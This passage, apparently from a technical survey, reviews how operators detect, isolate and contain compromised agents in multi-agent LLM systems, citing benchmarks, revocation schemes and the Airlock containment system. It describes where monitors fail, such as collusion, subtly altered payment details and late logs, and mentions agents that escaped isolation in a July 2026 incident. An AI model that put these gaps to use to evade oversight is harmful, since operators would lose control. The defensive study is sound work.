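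Darabi and colleagues tested misleading agents, error-prone agents and random changes to messages, but left colluding attackers to future work. Collusion could be a serious problem, because averaging spreads falsely low scores as readily as accurate ones. The model that extracts the signals also learns from labels the agents generate. The agents label an interaction abnormal if poor results follow it or if trust falls sharply. They might miss a payment to the wrong account, since it can look like a success until the supplier complains.

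### Questioning agents instead of only watching them

A passive detector can't catch a compromised agent until the agent does something unusual, which may be too late if it has a backdoor. If the agent comes from an outside supplier, the operator may not be allowed to inspect its weights either. *The Adaptive Interrogator* (Khan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case with a questioner that looks for such agents through conversation alone, using evolving strategies.

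The Arbiter, another design from 2026, is an agent that questions the others during their conversation. In tests, misalignment trained into an agent's weights was harder to detect than misalignment caused by instructions. This may be because bad instructions in the agent's context can affect its answer to almost any question, while a trained habit may appear only in particular situations. If this result holds generally, the compromises that are easier to detect are also easier to repair, because an operator can clear an agent's context but cannot easily remove a habit from its weights.

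### How the detectors compare

These results do not show which detector is best, because the researchers used different tasks, attacks and measures. Mateo-Torrejón and Sánchez-Macián (2026) note in *GAMMAF* that the field lacks a standard, reproducible environment for training and evaluating graph detectors, and they offer open-source software to provide one.

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared adapted versions of G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN with much simpler methods on records of real agent runs, including a collection of 376 attempts to fix software. It measured each detector by ROC-AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives a ROC-AUC of 0.5.

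G-Safeguard scored 0.828. In five repetitions with different random starting points, it averaged 0.824, while a linear model using hand-chosen features of the runs averaged 0.819, a difference that could easily be chance. Among methods that need no labels, GUARDIAN scored 0.767, and a general-purpose detector given only the size of each run and counts of its events scored 0.765. Failed runs in this collection tend to be shorter, so even a crude measure of length helps identify them. On 660 runs from tau-bench, a test of agents that use tools to serve customers, length was little help and no method scored above 0.665.

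The comparison is not entirely fair to the graph detectors. Zhao and colleagues had to adapt them to graphs of the steps within a run, and their version of GUARDIAN leaves out the part that reconstructs who communicates with whom. The runs also failed for ordinary reasons, not because of an attacker. Still, operators should try a simple detector first and adopt a graph detector only if it does better on their own system.

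*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 detection methods on teams of agents solving puzzles modelled on escape rooms. The teams ran on five language models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could automatically label every step as right or wrong. The detectors depended heavily on labelled training data, and their performance varied across language models.

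That variation is understandable, because the models fail at different tasks. GPT-5.4 got 65.6% of planning steps right, while DeepSeek-R1 got them all right. When the agents had to pick out a clue among distractions, GPT-5.4 succeeded 98.3% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 46.2%. After a model upgrade, a detector trained on the old model's normal behaviour may therefore raise false alarms or miss new kinds of error.

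Errors that start a chain of other errors were among the hardest to detect. This is a serious problem for quarantine, because a detector may flag Planner for repeating a false price and miss Reader, which supplied it. Language models also struggle to find the source of a failure. When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 records of 126 failed multi-agent runs, its first guess at the decisive mistake was correct in 45% of cases. In a separate test, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 guessed correctly the first time in 45% to 50% of cases.

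The tests of G-Safeguard, GUARDIAN and LumiMAS concentrate on agents that spread errors or disrupt the work, while CatchBench's recorded runs and MAADBench contain accidental failures. Neither group includes an agent that does its job well and occasionally changes one detail for an attacker's benefit. Such an agent is the greatest threat to the purchasing company, and embeddings are poorly suited to catching it, because a payment order with one wrong account number means almost the same as the correct order. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, criticise earlier graph detectors for relying on whole sentences, and add information about individual words. But the words alone cannot show which account number is correct, so the company still needs the provenance check described earlier.

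### What a flag can justify

If few agents are compromised, even an accurate detector will flag more sound agents than compromised ones. Suppose 5 of 1,000 agents are compromised, and a detector flags 95% of compromised agents and 5% of sound ones. On average, it flags 4.75 compromised agents and 49.75 of the 995 sound ones. Only 4.75 of the 54.5 flags, or about 9%, are correct.

In general, if a share π of agents is compromised, and the detector flags a share d of compromised agents and f of sound ones, the share of flags that are correct is

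dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π)).

The next table applies this formula to the detector in the example and to LumiMAS. On average, LumiMAS flagged 76.8% of failing runs and 26.7% of healthy ones before the language model reviewed the alarms.

| Share of agents or runs that are bad | Correct flags, 95% detection and 5% false alarms | Correct flags, LumiMAS average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 74% |
| 25% | 86% | 49% |
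| 5% | 50% | 13% |
| 0.5% | 9% | 1% |

Published tests usually correspond to the upper rows. Half of the runs in the LumiMAS tests contained failures, and in a GUARDIAN test with one attacker among four agents, 25% of the agents are compromised. An operator whose agents are nearly all sound should expect a far smaller share of flags to be correct than such tests suggest. If 0.5% of agents are compromised, the detector in the example would have to reduce its false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.5% for half its flags to be correct.

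Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely. G-Safeguard examines every agent after every round. If each check had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a sound agent would have a 64% chance of being flagged at least once in 20 rounds.

A second check can help a lot if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. With the same accuracy, it would flag 4.5 of the compromised agents a second time but only about 2.5 of the sound ones, so 64% of the agents with two flags would be compromised. Running the same detector on the same messages would not give independent errors, because an agent with an unusual but legitimate job would probably be flagged both times. Comparing the agent with its own baseline, or tracing the source of a disputed value, would provide more independent evidence.

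A map of trust links also helps an operator judge how likely a flag is to be correct. Suppose an investigation confirms that one agent is compromised, and that a fifth of the agents that used its output are compromised too. A flag on any agent that used that output is then correct 83% of the time, with the same detector as before. An operator can therefore respond more forcefully to a flag on one of these agents than to a flag elsewhere.

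How forcefully to respond depends on the costs. Suppose the detector in the example flags Payer, a compromised Payer would lose the company €5,000 in the next hour, and delaying all payments for an hour costs €50. With a 9% chance that the flag is correct, the delay is worthwhile because it prevents an expected loss of about €435. Rebuilding Payer for €1,000 is not worthwhile after one flag, but it would be after a second independent flag, which raises the expected loss to about €3,200.

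In a densely linked system, an operator may have only minutes to respond to a flag and no time for a second check. The immediate response must then be acceptable even when it is applied to ten uncompromised agents for every compromised one. Pausing an agent's riskiest actions and preserving its records can be acceptable at that rate, but deleting its memory would not be, because it could destroy useful work and the evidence needed to tell whether the flag was correct.

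## Isolating an agent by withdrawing its authority

An operator who suspects that an agent is compromised can withdraw part of its authority at first and the rest as evidence accumulates. Nichols and colleagues call this "staged agent containment". They propose restricting what the agent does, where it can go, whether it can copy itself and whom it can contact, but they leave the stages for engineers to design. The table shows one possible sequence of restrictions for Payer, from mildest to strictest.

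| Measure | What Payer loses | What Payer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Extra review | The freedom to pay without a person's approval | Prepare payments, read notes, send messages |
| Loss of particular tools | The payment tool | Read notes, send messages |
| Revoked credentials | Access to the bank and the shared memory | Send messages |
| No messages | Contact with the other agents | Run alone, for example during tests |
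| Full stop | Its running process | Nothing new, though orders it has already sent may go through |

If Payer has not been compromised, extra review takes a little of someone's time, while stopping Payer completely halts all purchasing. A single flag from a detector is often false, so the milder measures are a suitable response to it.

An instruction alone may not stop an agent from using a tool. The software in *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026) leaves the tool off the list that the agent reads at the start of a session, so the agent is less likely to plan to use it. The software also blocks any calls to the tool. Credentials are easier to withdraw if the agent never holds them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes systems in which an intermediary keeps the credentials. In such a system, Payer would ask the intermediary to contact the bank, and would have no copy of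 the bank credential to pass on.

Selective revocation also requires each agent to have its own identity. In *Optional Traps* (2026), the attacking agents had separate signed identities, and the defending software offered them a fake credential and revoked the access of any agent that used it. Three agents did, and the software denied all 58 of their later requests while the others kept their access. In another run, the same rule cut off a legitimate agent that had the correct credential but used the fake one.

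The strictest measures depend on the software that runs the agents. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the chipmaker NVIDIA says one of its designs can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary. Many operators have much weaker controls. Zhan and colleagues found that CrewAI, a common framework for building agent teams, had no stop command, only limits on time and number of steps. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that had already received a message kept working after the operator cancelled the job.

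### Half-finished tasks and logs

Nichols and colleagues also want agents to "fail gracefully or to a known state", as a self-driving taxi slows down and stops when something goes wrong. In its known state, Payer might make no new payments, keep a list of pending ones and alert the manager. A compromised Payer might not enter this state by itself, so software outside the agent must be able to impose it.

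The roadmap leaves open whether an agent should finish tasks that it started before the alarm. Finishing a task could complete a fraud, but stopping could leave the company with orders it never pays for. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows that stopping an agent may not stop the actions it has already set in motion. Suppose Payer schedules a payment at 9:55 for 10:30, and the company stops Payer and revokes its credential at 10:00. The bank may still pay at 10:30 because it accepted the order while the credential was valid.

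The signals the company receives at 10:00 prove little about that payment. A reply to a cancellation request may mean only that a service has tried to cancel. The end of Payer's process shows that one program has stopped, and the revocation prevents new uses of one credential. Zhu and Wang would add a "fence", a check at the point where an action takes effect. Once the company withdraws Payer's authority, a fence at the bank would reject any order that relied on it, including the one for 10:30.

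Each service then reports what it accepted before its fence was in place and whether anything remains open. The operator must also account for messages in transit, since two services can both report no remaining work while an order is travelling between them. If any of this evidence is missing, the result is "indeterminate", and waiting longer does not make it a success.

In a small test suite that used no outside services, a scheduled action still took effect in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one run that withdrew the agent's authority without a fence. Withdrawing the authority and using a fence blocked the action in two other runs. The tests demonstrate the mechanism, but a real bank might not offer a fence, in which case the company would have to treat the payment as unresolved.

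After fencing an agent, the operator can preserve useful work by letting a task continue under another valid source of authority that covers it. For the purchasing company, a sensible rule would be to hold every pending payment and let the manager approve or cancel each one without asking Payer.

The company also needs to preserve the evidence. Nichols and colleagues recommend keeping security logs running while the operator limits what the agent can write to memory, so that the agent cannot plant anything there for later. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) adds that audit records should be outside the agent's control. It proposes recording what triggered the alarm, which tool or output was at risk, what the operator did and what they removed from the agent's context. Such a record could show that Payer's strange order came from a particular note, which might still be in the shared memory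 after Payer has stopped.

### Revoking authority along a delegation chain

When an operator revokes an agent's authority, other agents may still hold permissions that they received from it. Suppose Planner and Checker have each given a currency-conversion agent, Converter, permission to read invoices, and Converter has passed that permission to a helper. If the operator begins to suspect Planner, it could revoke the permission from every agent that received it from Planner, directly or through another agent. But Converter and its helper would then lose access even though Checker's permission is still valid.

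Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define exactly which agents should lose authority. If G is the delegation graph and e is the delegation that the operator withdraws, the set is

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}).

reach(G) is the set of agents connected to a trusted source of authority by a chain of valid delegations. The backslash means "without", so T contains the agents that had such a chain before the withdrawal and have none after it. Withdrawing Planner's delegation to Converter leaves T empty, because Converter and its helper still have a chain through Checker. The rule assumes one valid source is enough, so it does not fit permissions that need several approvals.

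An operator who withdraws several delegations at once has to remove them all from the graph before calculating T. If Planner and Checker are both suspect, calculating T separately for each would leave Converter with its access, because each calculation would still include the other agent's delegation. In tests on random graphs, combining the results of separate calculations missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

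Liu and colleagues also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input on LangGraph, a widely used agent framework. In the 320 withdrawals where an agent had a second source of authority, their method always preserved the agent's access, while revoking everything downstream always removed it. Revocation limited to the first organisation missed all 880 cases in which an agent in another organisation should have lost authority. The researchers designed the workflows and ran each combination 20 times, so these counts confirm the logic but don't show how often such cases arise in practice.

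The failures across organisations are harder to fix than the others. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), points out that an organisation can act alone only where it governs every agent. If Converter's helper belongs to a supplier, the company can announce that it has withdrawn the permission and have its own systems refuse the helper's requests, but it can't make the supplier's systems refuse them.

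### How long a revoked credential keeps working

Revocation takes time to take effect because services often accept a credential until it expires, without checking whether the issuer has revoked it. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) calculates the exposure as the agent's speed multiplied by the credential's lifetime. The table gives results for a simulated agent that takes 100 actions per tick, the simulator's unit of time.

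| How the credential stops working | Actions after revocation |
|---|---|
| It expires after 60 ticks | 6,000 |
| The agent checks its status every 23 ticks | 2,400 |
| The issuer sends a notice that takes 5 ticks to arrive | 500 |
| It expires after 50 uses | 50 |

A shorter lifetime therefore helps, but a limit on uses works however fast the agent acts. The drawback is that the agent must renew its credential more often, once every 50 actions if the limit is 50. The advantage largely disappears for slow agents. In a simulated bank where each agent acted in about half of the ticks, the four methods allowed between 15 and 35 unauthorised actions on average, and immediate notices allowed the fewest.

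Counting uses also doesn't account for how much harm each one does. One large payment matters more than fifty harmless lookups, and a compromised agent could use its remaining allowance on the most harmful actions available. Payer should therefore need a new credential for every payment.

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes giving subagents credentials that stay valid only while their parent agent keeps proving that it is active. When the operator stops the parent, its subagents' credentials soon lapse too. According to *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026), this delay is limited if the system's clocks and keys work as intended. A compromised parent that is still running could keep its subagents' credentials valid, so the operator also has to stop its proofs.

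### How Agent-ZTA contains one branch

Revoking a suspected agent's permissions is a blunt response, because the agent may need them again an hour later. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) describes a system that leaves an agent's credentials in place but changes what the agent can do with them. The name refers to zero-trust architecture, in which software checks each request afresh instead of relying on an earlier approval.

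In simplified notation, the actions open to an agent are

E = D ∩ C ∩ K.

An agent's authority, E, is the intersection of three sets of permissions. D is everything the chain of delegations permits, C is what the current containment mode allows, and K is what the operator's policy allows given the condition of the agent and of the agents above it in the chain. A security event can therefore shrink an agent's authority but can never extend it beyond D.

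Suppose a manager delegates authority for a purchase to Planner, which passes it to Checker, which passes it to Payer. Payer is allowed to read the bank account and pay from it. If a detector reports that Planner is compromised, Checker and Payer can be restricted too, because they rely on Planner's delegation. If Payer reads a malicious invoice, the agents above it can also be affected. Checker then has to reassess its actions on that purchase, but it can continue to approve others. Khan and Syed call each line of work, such as a single purchase, a branch.

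The policy puts an affected branch into one of two modes, "restricted" or "jail". In jail mode, the agents might be able to read diagnostic material but not make payments or delegate tasks. When Payer asks to make a payment, software outside the language model handles the request in six steps.

1. It confirms Payer's identity and the chain of delegations behind the request.
2. It checks that the payment is within D.
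3. It looks up which agents above Payer matter for payments.
4. It reads the latest reports on those agents, on Payer and on the branch, and refuses the payment if a required report is missing or out of date.
5. It applies the branch's mode and the other restrictions in the policy.
6. It lets the payment through only if every check has succeeded. The next payment needs a new decision.

Khan and Syed have not tested Agent-ZTA in a running system. They evaluate it by deriving five properties from its rules and working through six decisions, which the table applies to the purchasing company. Under the policy in this example, Planner's condition matters for payments but not for reading.

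| Situation | Decision |
|---|---|
| All agents are normal | Payer may read and pay |
| Planner's condition has deteriorated | Payer may read but not pay |
| The report on Planner is missing or out of date | Payer may not pay |
| Payer has read malicious input, and its branch is in jail mode | Payer may not pay on this branch; other branches continue |
| An agent outside the chain has deteriorated | No new restriction |
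| The payment exceeds what the manager delegated | Payer may not pay, whatever the agents' condition |

These decisions follow from the rules, so they don't show how well the system would contain a real attack or how much it would slow the agents down. Refusing payments when a report is missing is cautious, but it means that a failure in the monitoring software would stop the company's purchasing. Jail mode only restricts permissions, so the operator needs a separate sandbox, an isolated environment in which the agent runs, to keep the agent from reaching anything else.

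The fifth row shows a more serious gap. If Reader has its own delegation from the manager, Reader isn't in the chain that leads to Payer. Payer could then still pay after Reader is confirmed compromised, even though Payer reads Reader's notes. Agent-ZTA misses this because it follows the delegation graph, and the danger here spreads through the provenance graph.

### Blocking actions when the reviewer is compromised

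An agent that reviews other agents' work may itself be compromised. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested whether a separate permission check could still prevent harm. In their system, a Supervisor hands out tasks, a Researcher gathers information, a Validator approves or rejects actions, and an Executor carries them out on a database of email records. They used 36 safe and 24 unsafe tasks and one model, Gemma 4 31B, for the agents, and ran the main tests three times.

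Before the Executor acts, the authorisation layer checks for a signed token, valid for one task and one use, and compares the action with a policy that lists permitted actions. The policy check does not depend on the Validator's assessment.

Two measures separate a failure of the Validator from harm to the database. The judgement bypass rate is the share of attacked unsafe tasks in which the attack bypassed the Validator's review. The unsafe action rate is the share of unsafe tasks that the Executor carried out. In the memory-poisoning attack, Safin and colleagues replaced the Validator with a program that forged approvals and held the key for signing tokens, so the bypass rate was 100% by design. The unsafe action rate was 100% without the authorisation layer and 0% with it.

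That 0% is less impressive than it sounds, because the policy in the main tests used the same labels that decided whether a task counted as unsafe. Safin and colleagues repeated the tests with a handwritten policy that had no access to the labels, and the rate was again 0%. But they wrote both the policy and the tasks, and the policy matched the labels on all 60 tasks. The study shows that a correct policy still works when the reviewing agent fails, but not how hard it is to write one for a real company.

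The study then tested the two checks separately, in a single run of the 60 tasks. The token alone was no better than no protection, because the attacker had the key and could sign its own approvals. The policy alone worked as well as both together. Tokens might still stop an attacker without the key, but the study did not test that case.

A second attack put a fake approval in a document that the Researcher retrieved. The Validator never approved an unsafe task, even without the authorisation layer, but the fake approval led it to reject many safe ones. With the layer in place, the Validator rejected 49.1% of safe tasks, though this figure varied widely between repetitions. The layer could not prevent these rejections because it can only block what the Validator has approved.

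Safin and colleagues therefore added an Observer, another call to the same model, which removes claims that someone has already approved a task before the Validator processes them. The share of safe tasks rejected fell to 7.4%. The Validator also became more permissive in general and approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, all of which the authorisation layer blocked. The fake approvals were conspicuous, so the Observer would probably miss more of them if they were subtler. The policy does not have this weakness because it does not use the retrieved documents.

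### Tying permissions to a trust score

An operator could also let software withdraw permissions as an agent's record worsens. DynaTrust replaces an agent whose trust score falls below a single threshold, while *Trust-Gated Capability Control* sets a separate threshold for each permission. The second approach is meant to ease the trade-off between task success and the exposure that comes with greater trust. A score based only on cooperation would let a cooperative but unreliable agent keep its permissions.

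The system instead scores five "layers" of trust: whether the agent's claims are reliable, whether it behaves cooperatively, whether it keeps to its role, whether it is accountable to others and whether it follows the institution's rules. Each score Tₗ is a Beta score that gradually forgets old evidence and gives failures extra weight. The system then lowers a layer's score if the layers it depends on are weak:

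T̃ₗ = Tₗ · ∏ₖ (1 − Cₗₖ(1 − Tₖ)).

The product covers the layers k that come before layer l, and Cₗₖ, between 0 and 1, is how much layer l depends on layer k. The composite score is

Φ = (Σₗ αₗ T̃ₗᵖ)^(1/p).

The weights αₗ add up to 1 and shift towards the layers that have recently caused the most failures. The exponent p is negative, which pulls the composite Φ towards the weakest layer. An agent receives a permission only if Φ reaches the threshold for that permission and the value of every layer it requires is high enough. The software repeats the calculation at each step, so permissions can lapse automatically.

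Suppose all five layers score 0.75 and have equal weights, p is −6, and each of the other layers depends on reliability with C = 0.5. The composite is 0.67. If reliability drops to 0.3 while the other scores stay the same, the composite falls to 0.38. A simple average would fall only from 0.75 to 0.66, which is still above a threshold of 0.55, so the agent would keep its permission.

The evaluation simulates a single agent and uses no language model. At step 80, the agent's reliability falls from about 0.9 to 0.3, but the agent remains cooperative. Over 400 runs, the system revoked a high-risk permission a mean of 3.1 steps later (median 2). A rule based only on cooperation would never have revoked the permission.

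The speed may be due more to the threshold than to the method. With the simulation's settings, three steps lower the average reliability score only from 0.75 to about 0.68. The composite must therefore have been close to the threshold of 0.55 before anything went wrong, and an honest agent might lose its permission after a few unlucky mistakes. The results do not include how often that happened. The simulation also has no tasks for the agent to complete, so it does not test the claim that the method breaks the trade-off between task success and exposure. In a real system, the method would also need a check that detects when the agent's claims become unreliable, and a false bank account number might pass such a check.

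### Harm that needs no extra authority

Permission checks do little against an agent that misuses permissions it is supposed to have, which is why most of the attempts at direct harm succeeded in Muruaga's tests. The policy in Safin and colleagues' study has the same limitation, because it checks the type of action and the data involved but not the reason for the action. If the company's policy permits payments to suppliers and doesn't list their account numbers, it will also permit a payment to a fraudulent account that Payer believes is a supplier's. The company could require a person to approve every new account, but someone who relies on the same false note may approve the fraudulent one.

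Revocation also leaves an agent with whatever it has already learned. Parakhin gives the example of an agent that has read 50 records and still has them in its context after losing access to the database. If the agent can still send messages, it can pass the records on, so an operator worried about a leak has to block its messages as well as revoke its credentials.

Stopping an agent completely does not undo its influence on other agents. If the company stops Reader at noon, Payer still has valid credentials and may use a false account number that Reader wrote to the shared memory at 11:00. To prevent the payment, the company has to find the false number and everything that depends on it.

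## Tracing and containing work that a suspect has already influenced

Zhan and colleagues used a smart-home service with three scripted agents to measure how much harm a bad output can still do once other agents have read it. A planner writes a schedule for the devices once, at the start. An assistant reads the schedule, answers users' questions and sometimes switches a desk lamp. A third agent operates two other devices and never reads the schedule. The researchers put a wrong entry in the schedule and raised an alarm about it 15 seconds after the assistant started work.

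By then, in a typical run, the error had reached 15 of the 81 tasks, and seven bad lamp commands had gone through. The table shows what happened after the alarm, averaged over five runs.

| Response | Bad lamp commands | Replies affected by the bad schedule | Commands from the third agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Reject the planner's output | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Cut the planner's outgoing links | 11 | 33 | 10 |
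| Stop the planner's team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block every device command | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, minimum-cost cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Rejecting the schedule made no difference, because the assistant had already read it and kept it in its memory. Cutting the planner's links, which is how G-Safeguard responds to a suspect, prevented only two of the 13 commands. Cancelling queued commands would not have helped much either, because the agents had issued only one of the 76 bad actions that were still preventable when a late alarm went off.

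In this case, stopping the whole team and Airlock's full quarantine both protected the lamp but shut down the assistant. Airlock's minimum-cost cut kept the assistant running, but every reply was still affected by the bad schedule, so the cut was better only if a possibly wrong answer is better than none.

Airlock also did worse than the simpler response of rejecting the schedule when the alarm came before the assistant had read it. Rejecting the schedule kept all 45 replies correct. Both versions of Airlock averaged nine correct replies, because they blocked the schedule in time in only one run out of five.

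### Tracing what the bad output has reached

Airlock needs a record of which agent read what. Each computer in the system runs a program called a site daemon, which agents must use to send messages, read or write shared data, or act on the outside world. The daemon logs each of these events, and a central controller joins the logs into a provenance graph. The agents hold no device credentials, so they cannot switch a lamp on or off or make a payment without the daemon.

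When an alarm identifies a bad output, the controller marks it as tainted and works forward through the graph. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, traces this approach to information-flow control, an older branch of computer security that restricts where data from each source may go. In Airlock, a task or output v is tainted under the following rule:

taint(v) ⇔ v ∈ X₀, or some u → v has taint(u) and t_taint(u) ≤ t_use(u → v).

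The outputs or tasks that the alarm identified, X₀, are tainted. Anything else is tainted if it used something that was already tainted at the time. Suppose Reader opens a malicious page at 11:00. A plan that Planner wrote from Reader's 10:50 findings is clean, but a plan based on the 11:10 findings is tainted. Later work in the same conversation is also tainted, because the agent still has the bad findings in its context.

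An operator can't easily find the affected agents by looking for unusual activity. *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared the amount of text that agents processed with and without corrupted information. When the corruption silently changed the meaning of their work, the median amount was normal. Of all the corrupted runs that processed less than 1.2 times the normal amount of text, 76.2% ended in a wrong answer.

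The taint rule tends to mark too much. Unless an agent declares which inputs it used, Airlock assumes the agent used everything it received. In a trial where three coding assistants revised a document, Airlock marked 11 of the 22 entries on their message board because of three pieces of writing based on an outdated version. The taint also remained when an agent read a marked entry to correct it. Zhan and colleagues suggest letting someone formally approve the repaired version.

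Full quarantine pauses every task that the trace identifies as tainted, withdraws its right to act, and holds all tainted outputs and pending actions. If Payer has read Reader's bad note, this means pausing Payer, so the company can't pay any supplier until someone has dealt with the problem.

### Choosing the cheapest safe cut

Airlock can instead look for the least disruptive set of actions that keeps the taint from reaching payments, device commands and anything else the operator has chosen to protect. It builds a second graph containing only the work in progress and the next steps that each agent's permissions allow. It then connects the tainted work to a starting point, s, and the protected actions to an end point, t.

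Each containment action a, such as pausing a task or revoking a permission, removes a set of links R(a) from this graph. Its cost c(a) is an estimate of the healthy work it would stop. Airlock looks for the set of actions C that solves

minimise Σ c(a) over a in C, so that no path from s to t remains after removing every R̂(a).

R̂(a) contains only the links that the action can remove in time:

R̂(a) = {e ∈ R(a) : t_now + β + L(a) < d(e)}.

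L(a) is the time a command needs to reach the right computer and take effect, β is a small allowance for planning, and d(e) is the earliest time something could pass along link e. A command that would arrive after that deadline gets no credit for the link.

Suppose Reader has picked up a false account number. Planner has read it in Reader's findings and is writing a plan. The number is also in a note in the shared memory, which Payer will read when the plan arrives. The table lists the company's options, with invented costs and times. The times include β.

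| Action | Cost | Takes effect after | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold Reader's note | €10 | 0.5 seconds | The note reaching Payer |
| Hold Planner | €100 | 2 seconds | The plan reaching Checker |
| Revoke Payer's spending right | €300 | 0.5 seconds | Any payment |
| Stop everything | €1,000 | 2 seconds | All activity |

If Planner needs another five seconds to finish the plan, the cheapest safe choice is to hold both Planner and the note, which costs €110. Holding Planner alone would leave the route through the shared memory open.

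Suppose Planner will send the plan in one second and the payment could leave half a second later. The commands to hold Planner and to stop everything, which is the most expensive option, would both arrive too late. The company has to revoke Payer's spending right, at a cost of €300. If the payment is instead due in 0.3 seconds, no command can arrive in time, and the company will have to try to get the money back from the bank.

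False alarms make the difference in cost more important. If only 9% of flags are correct, as in the earlier detector example, the company responds to about 11 flags for every compromised agent it catches. Those responses cost about €1,200 if the company makes the €110 cut each time, and about €11,000 if it stops everything each time.

Finding the least disruptive set of actions can be very hard, because one action may remove links in several parts of the graph. It is easy when the actions available at each agent are nested. For example, pausing Payer blocks everything that revoking its spending right would block, and more. The problem then reduces to a standard maximum-flow calculation, which took Airlock about 0.03 milliseconds. Building and solving the graph took about a tenth of a second in total.

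### Fencing first and releasing later

Agents keep working while the controller calculates and its commands travel. Planner might send its plan to Checker just before the hold arrives, and the log of that message might reach the controller even later. Airlock therefore blocks broadly at first and narrows the block once it has traced the taint. Zhan and colleagues call this "fence-then-prune".

1. The controller sends out the cheapest cut it can find. It also tells the daemons to hold anything new from agents that the taint could still reach. If a protected action is due very soon, it temporarily freezes everything that leaves the tainted tasks.
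2. Each daemon confirms that the commands are in force and reports its current position in its log. The controller reads every log up to that position, updates the taint, and checks that no route to a protected action is open.
3. Once the check succeeds, the controller calculates the cheapest cut again. It applies the new cut and lifts a temporary hold only if the remaining ones still block every route. Revoked permissions stay revoked.

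If a log or a confirmation is missing, the controller marks the result as indeterminate and keeps all the holds. Zhan and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no tainted action reaches a protected target after the check in step 2 has succeeded. The proof does not cover actions that take effect before then. In their main tests, the check succeeded a median of 0.18 seconds after the alarm, and within 0.55 seconds in 90% of runs.

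Holding the agents' new output is essential. In an abstract model of the protocol, bad actions got through in 31 of 400 runs when the hold covered only the agents nearest the source.

### How much healthy work survives

Zhan and colleagues compared the responses on seven workflows in which seven scripted agents worked across three sites. The next table covers 54 runs with a fault. A run counts as clean if no tainted action reached a protected target after the alarm. Work kept is the share of at-risk healthy work that the agents finished without redoing it.

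| Response | Clean runs out of 54 | Work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the source's output | 3 | 100% |
| Cut the source's links | 12 | 100% |
| Stop the source's team | 15 | 99% |
| Stop everything downstream in the plan | 54 | 38% |
| Block all protected actions | 54 | 65% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 54 | 83% |
| Airlock, minimum-cost cut | 54 | 100% |

Stopping the source's team usually failed because the bad output had already reached another team. The two broad responses that didn't use a trace were safe, but they lost a considerable amount of healthy work.

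The controls in existing agent software had similar problems. A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, can cancel a single agent, which gave a clean result in 12 of 42 runs. Cancelling every agent was always clean but kept none of the work. LangGraph can return a workflow to a point before the fault and run it again. Doing this was clean in all 18 runs, and the healthy tasks usually finished eventually, but only 16% of the work survived without being repeated. The agents also repeated 25 actions on outside systems.

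Full quarantine and the minimum-cost cut are closer than the table suggests. Across 48 matched runs, the cut kept 4.3 percentage points more work on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Full quarantine needed fewer than half as many control messages as the cut. A simpler method that picks actions one at a time by cost did about as well as the exact calculation.

In ten runs where tainted agents kept creating new tasks and taking undeclared actions, the cut kept all the healthy work, while full quarantine kept 54%. But in 1,860 simulated pairs of runs where the fault spread the same way, the cut kept 0.76 percentage points less work than full quarantine and was clean 0.91 percentage points more often. The large gain may therefore be specific to the workflow in the ten runs.

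Part of the explanation may be that Airlock is poor at estimating how much computing work a cut will destroy. Its estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.13 with the actual amount, where 1 would be a perfect match. It tends to assume that revoking an idle agent's permissions will destroy almost no work, even if the agent has work planned for later. When the researchers recalculated the estimates afterwards to include planned work, the correlation rose to 0.7.

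A separate trial used language models and real lamps. Agents prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar, and the researchers corrupted one booking. The trial covered six combinations of models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 and a mixture of Opus and Qwen. The model that read the false booking accepted it in every run with a fault. Without containment, the agents running on Gemma 4 and the three commercial models took 75 wrong actions after the alarm in 20 runs. With either version of Airlock, no combination took any wrong actions after the alarm.

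In this trial, the cut was more useful than full quarantine. When the fault affected the whole plan, the assistant could answer none of its six questions under full quarantine, but it answered five correctly with the cut. The sixth was about the room with the false booking.

### Where Airlock's guarantee ends

Airlock assumes that agents do not try to evade it and that every relevant message and action passes through a daemon. The agents in the July 2026 incident, which Zhan and colleagues use to motivate their work, escaped their isolation by exploiting unknown flaws, so Airlock's proof would not apply to agents like these. Its tests cover corrupted data and agents that misbehave within the system, but not a deliberate attack on the containment software.

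The proof also assumes that the origin of the fault is known. In most of the tests the alarm identified the true source, but a real detector might flag Planner for repeating Reader's mistake. Airlock can search backwards for possible sources, but in 36 runs where the alarm reported only a symptom, Airlock always ranked the symptom first and the true source second. Starting containment from the symptom still worked in 27 of those runs, but failed in the other nine because the source had also fed branches that the symptom had not affected.

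The prototype does not yet scale to large groups. With 63 agents, the central controller typically received log entries about 30 to 90 seconds late. It did not confirm containment in any of the 22 runs, and bad actions followed the alarm in 21 of them. The controller correctly kept its holds in place, but it can't stop an action before it receives the log entries showing what led to it. Logging would have to be much faster to handle the thousand-agent board of July 2026.

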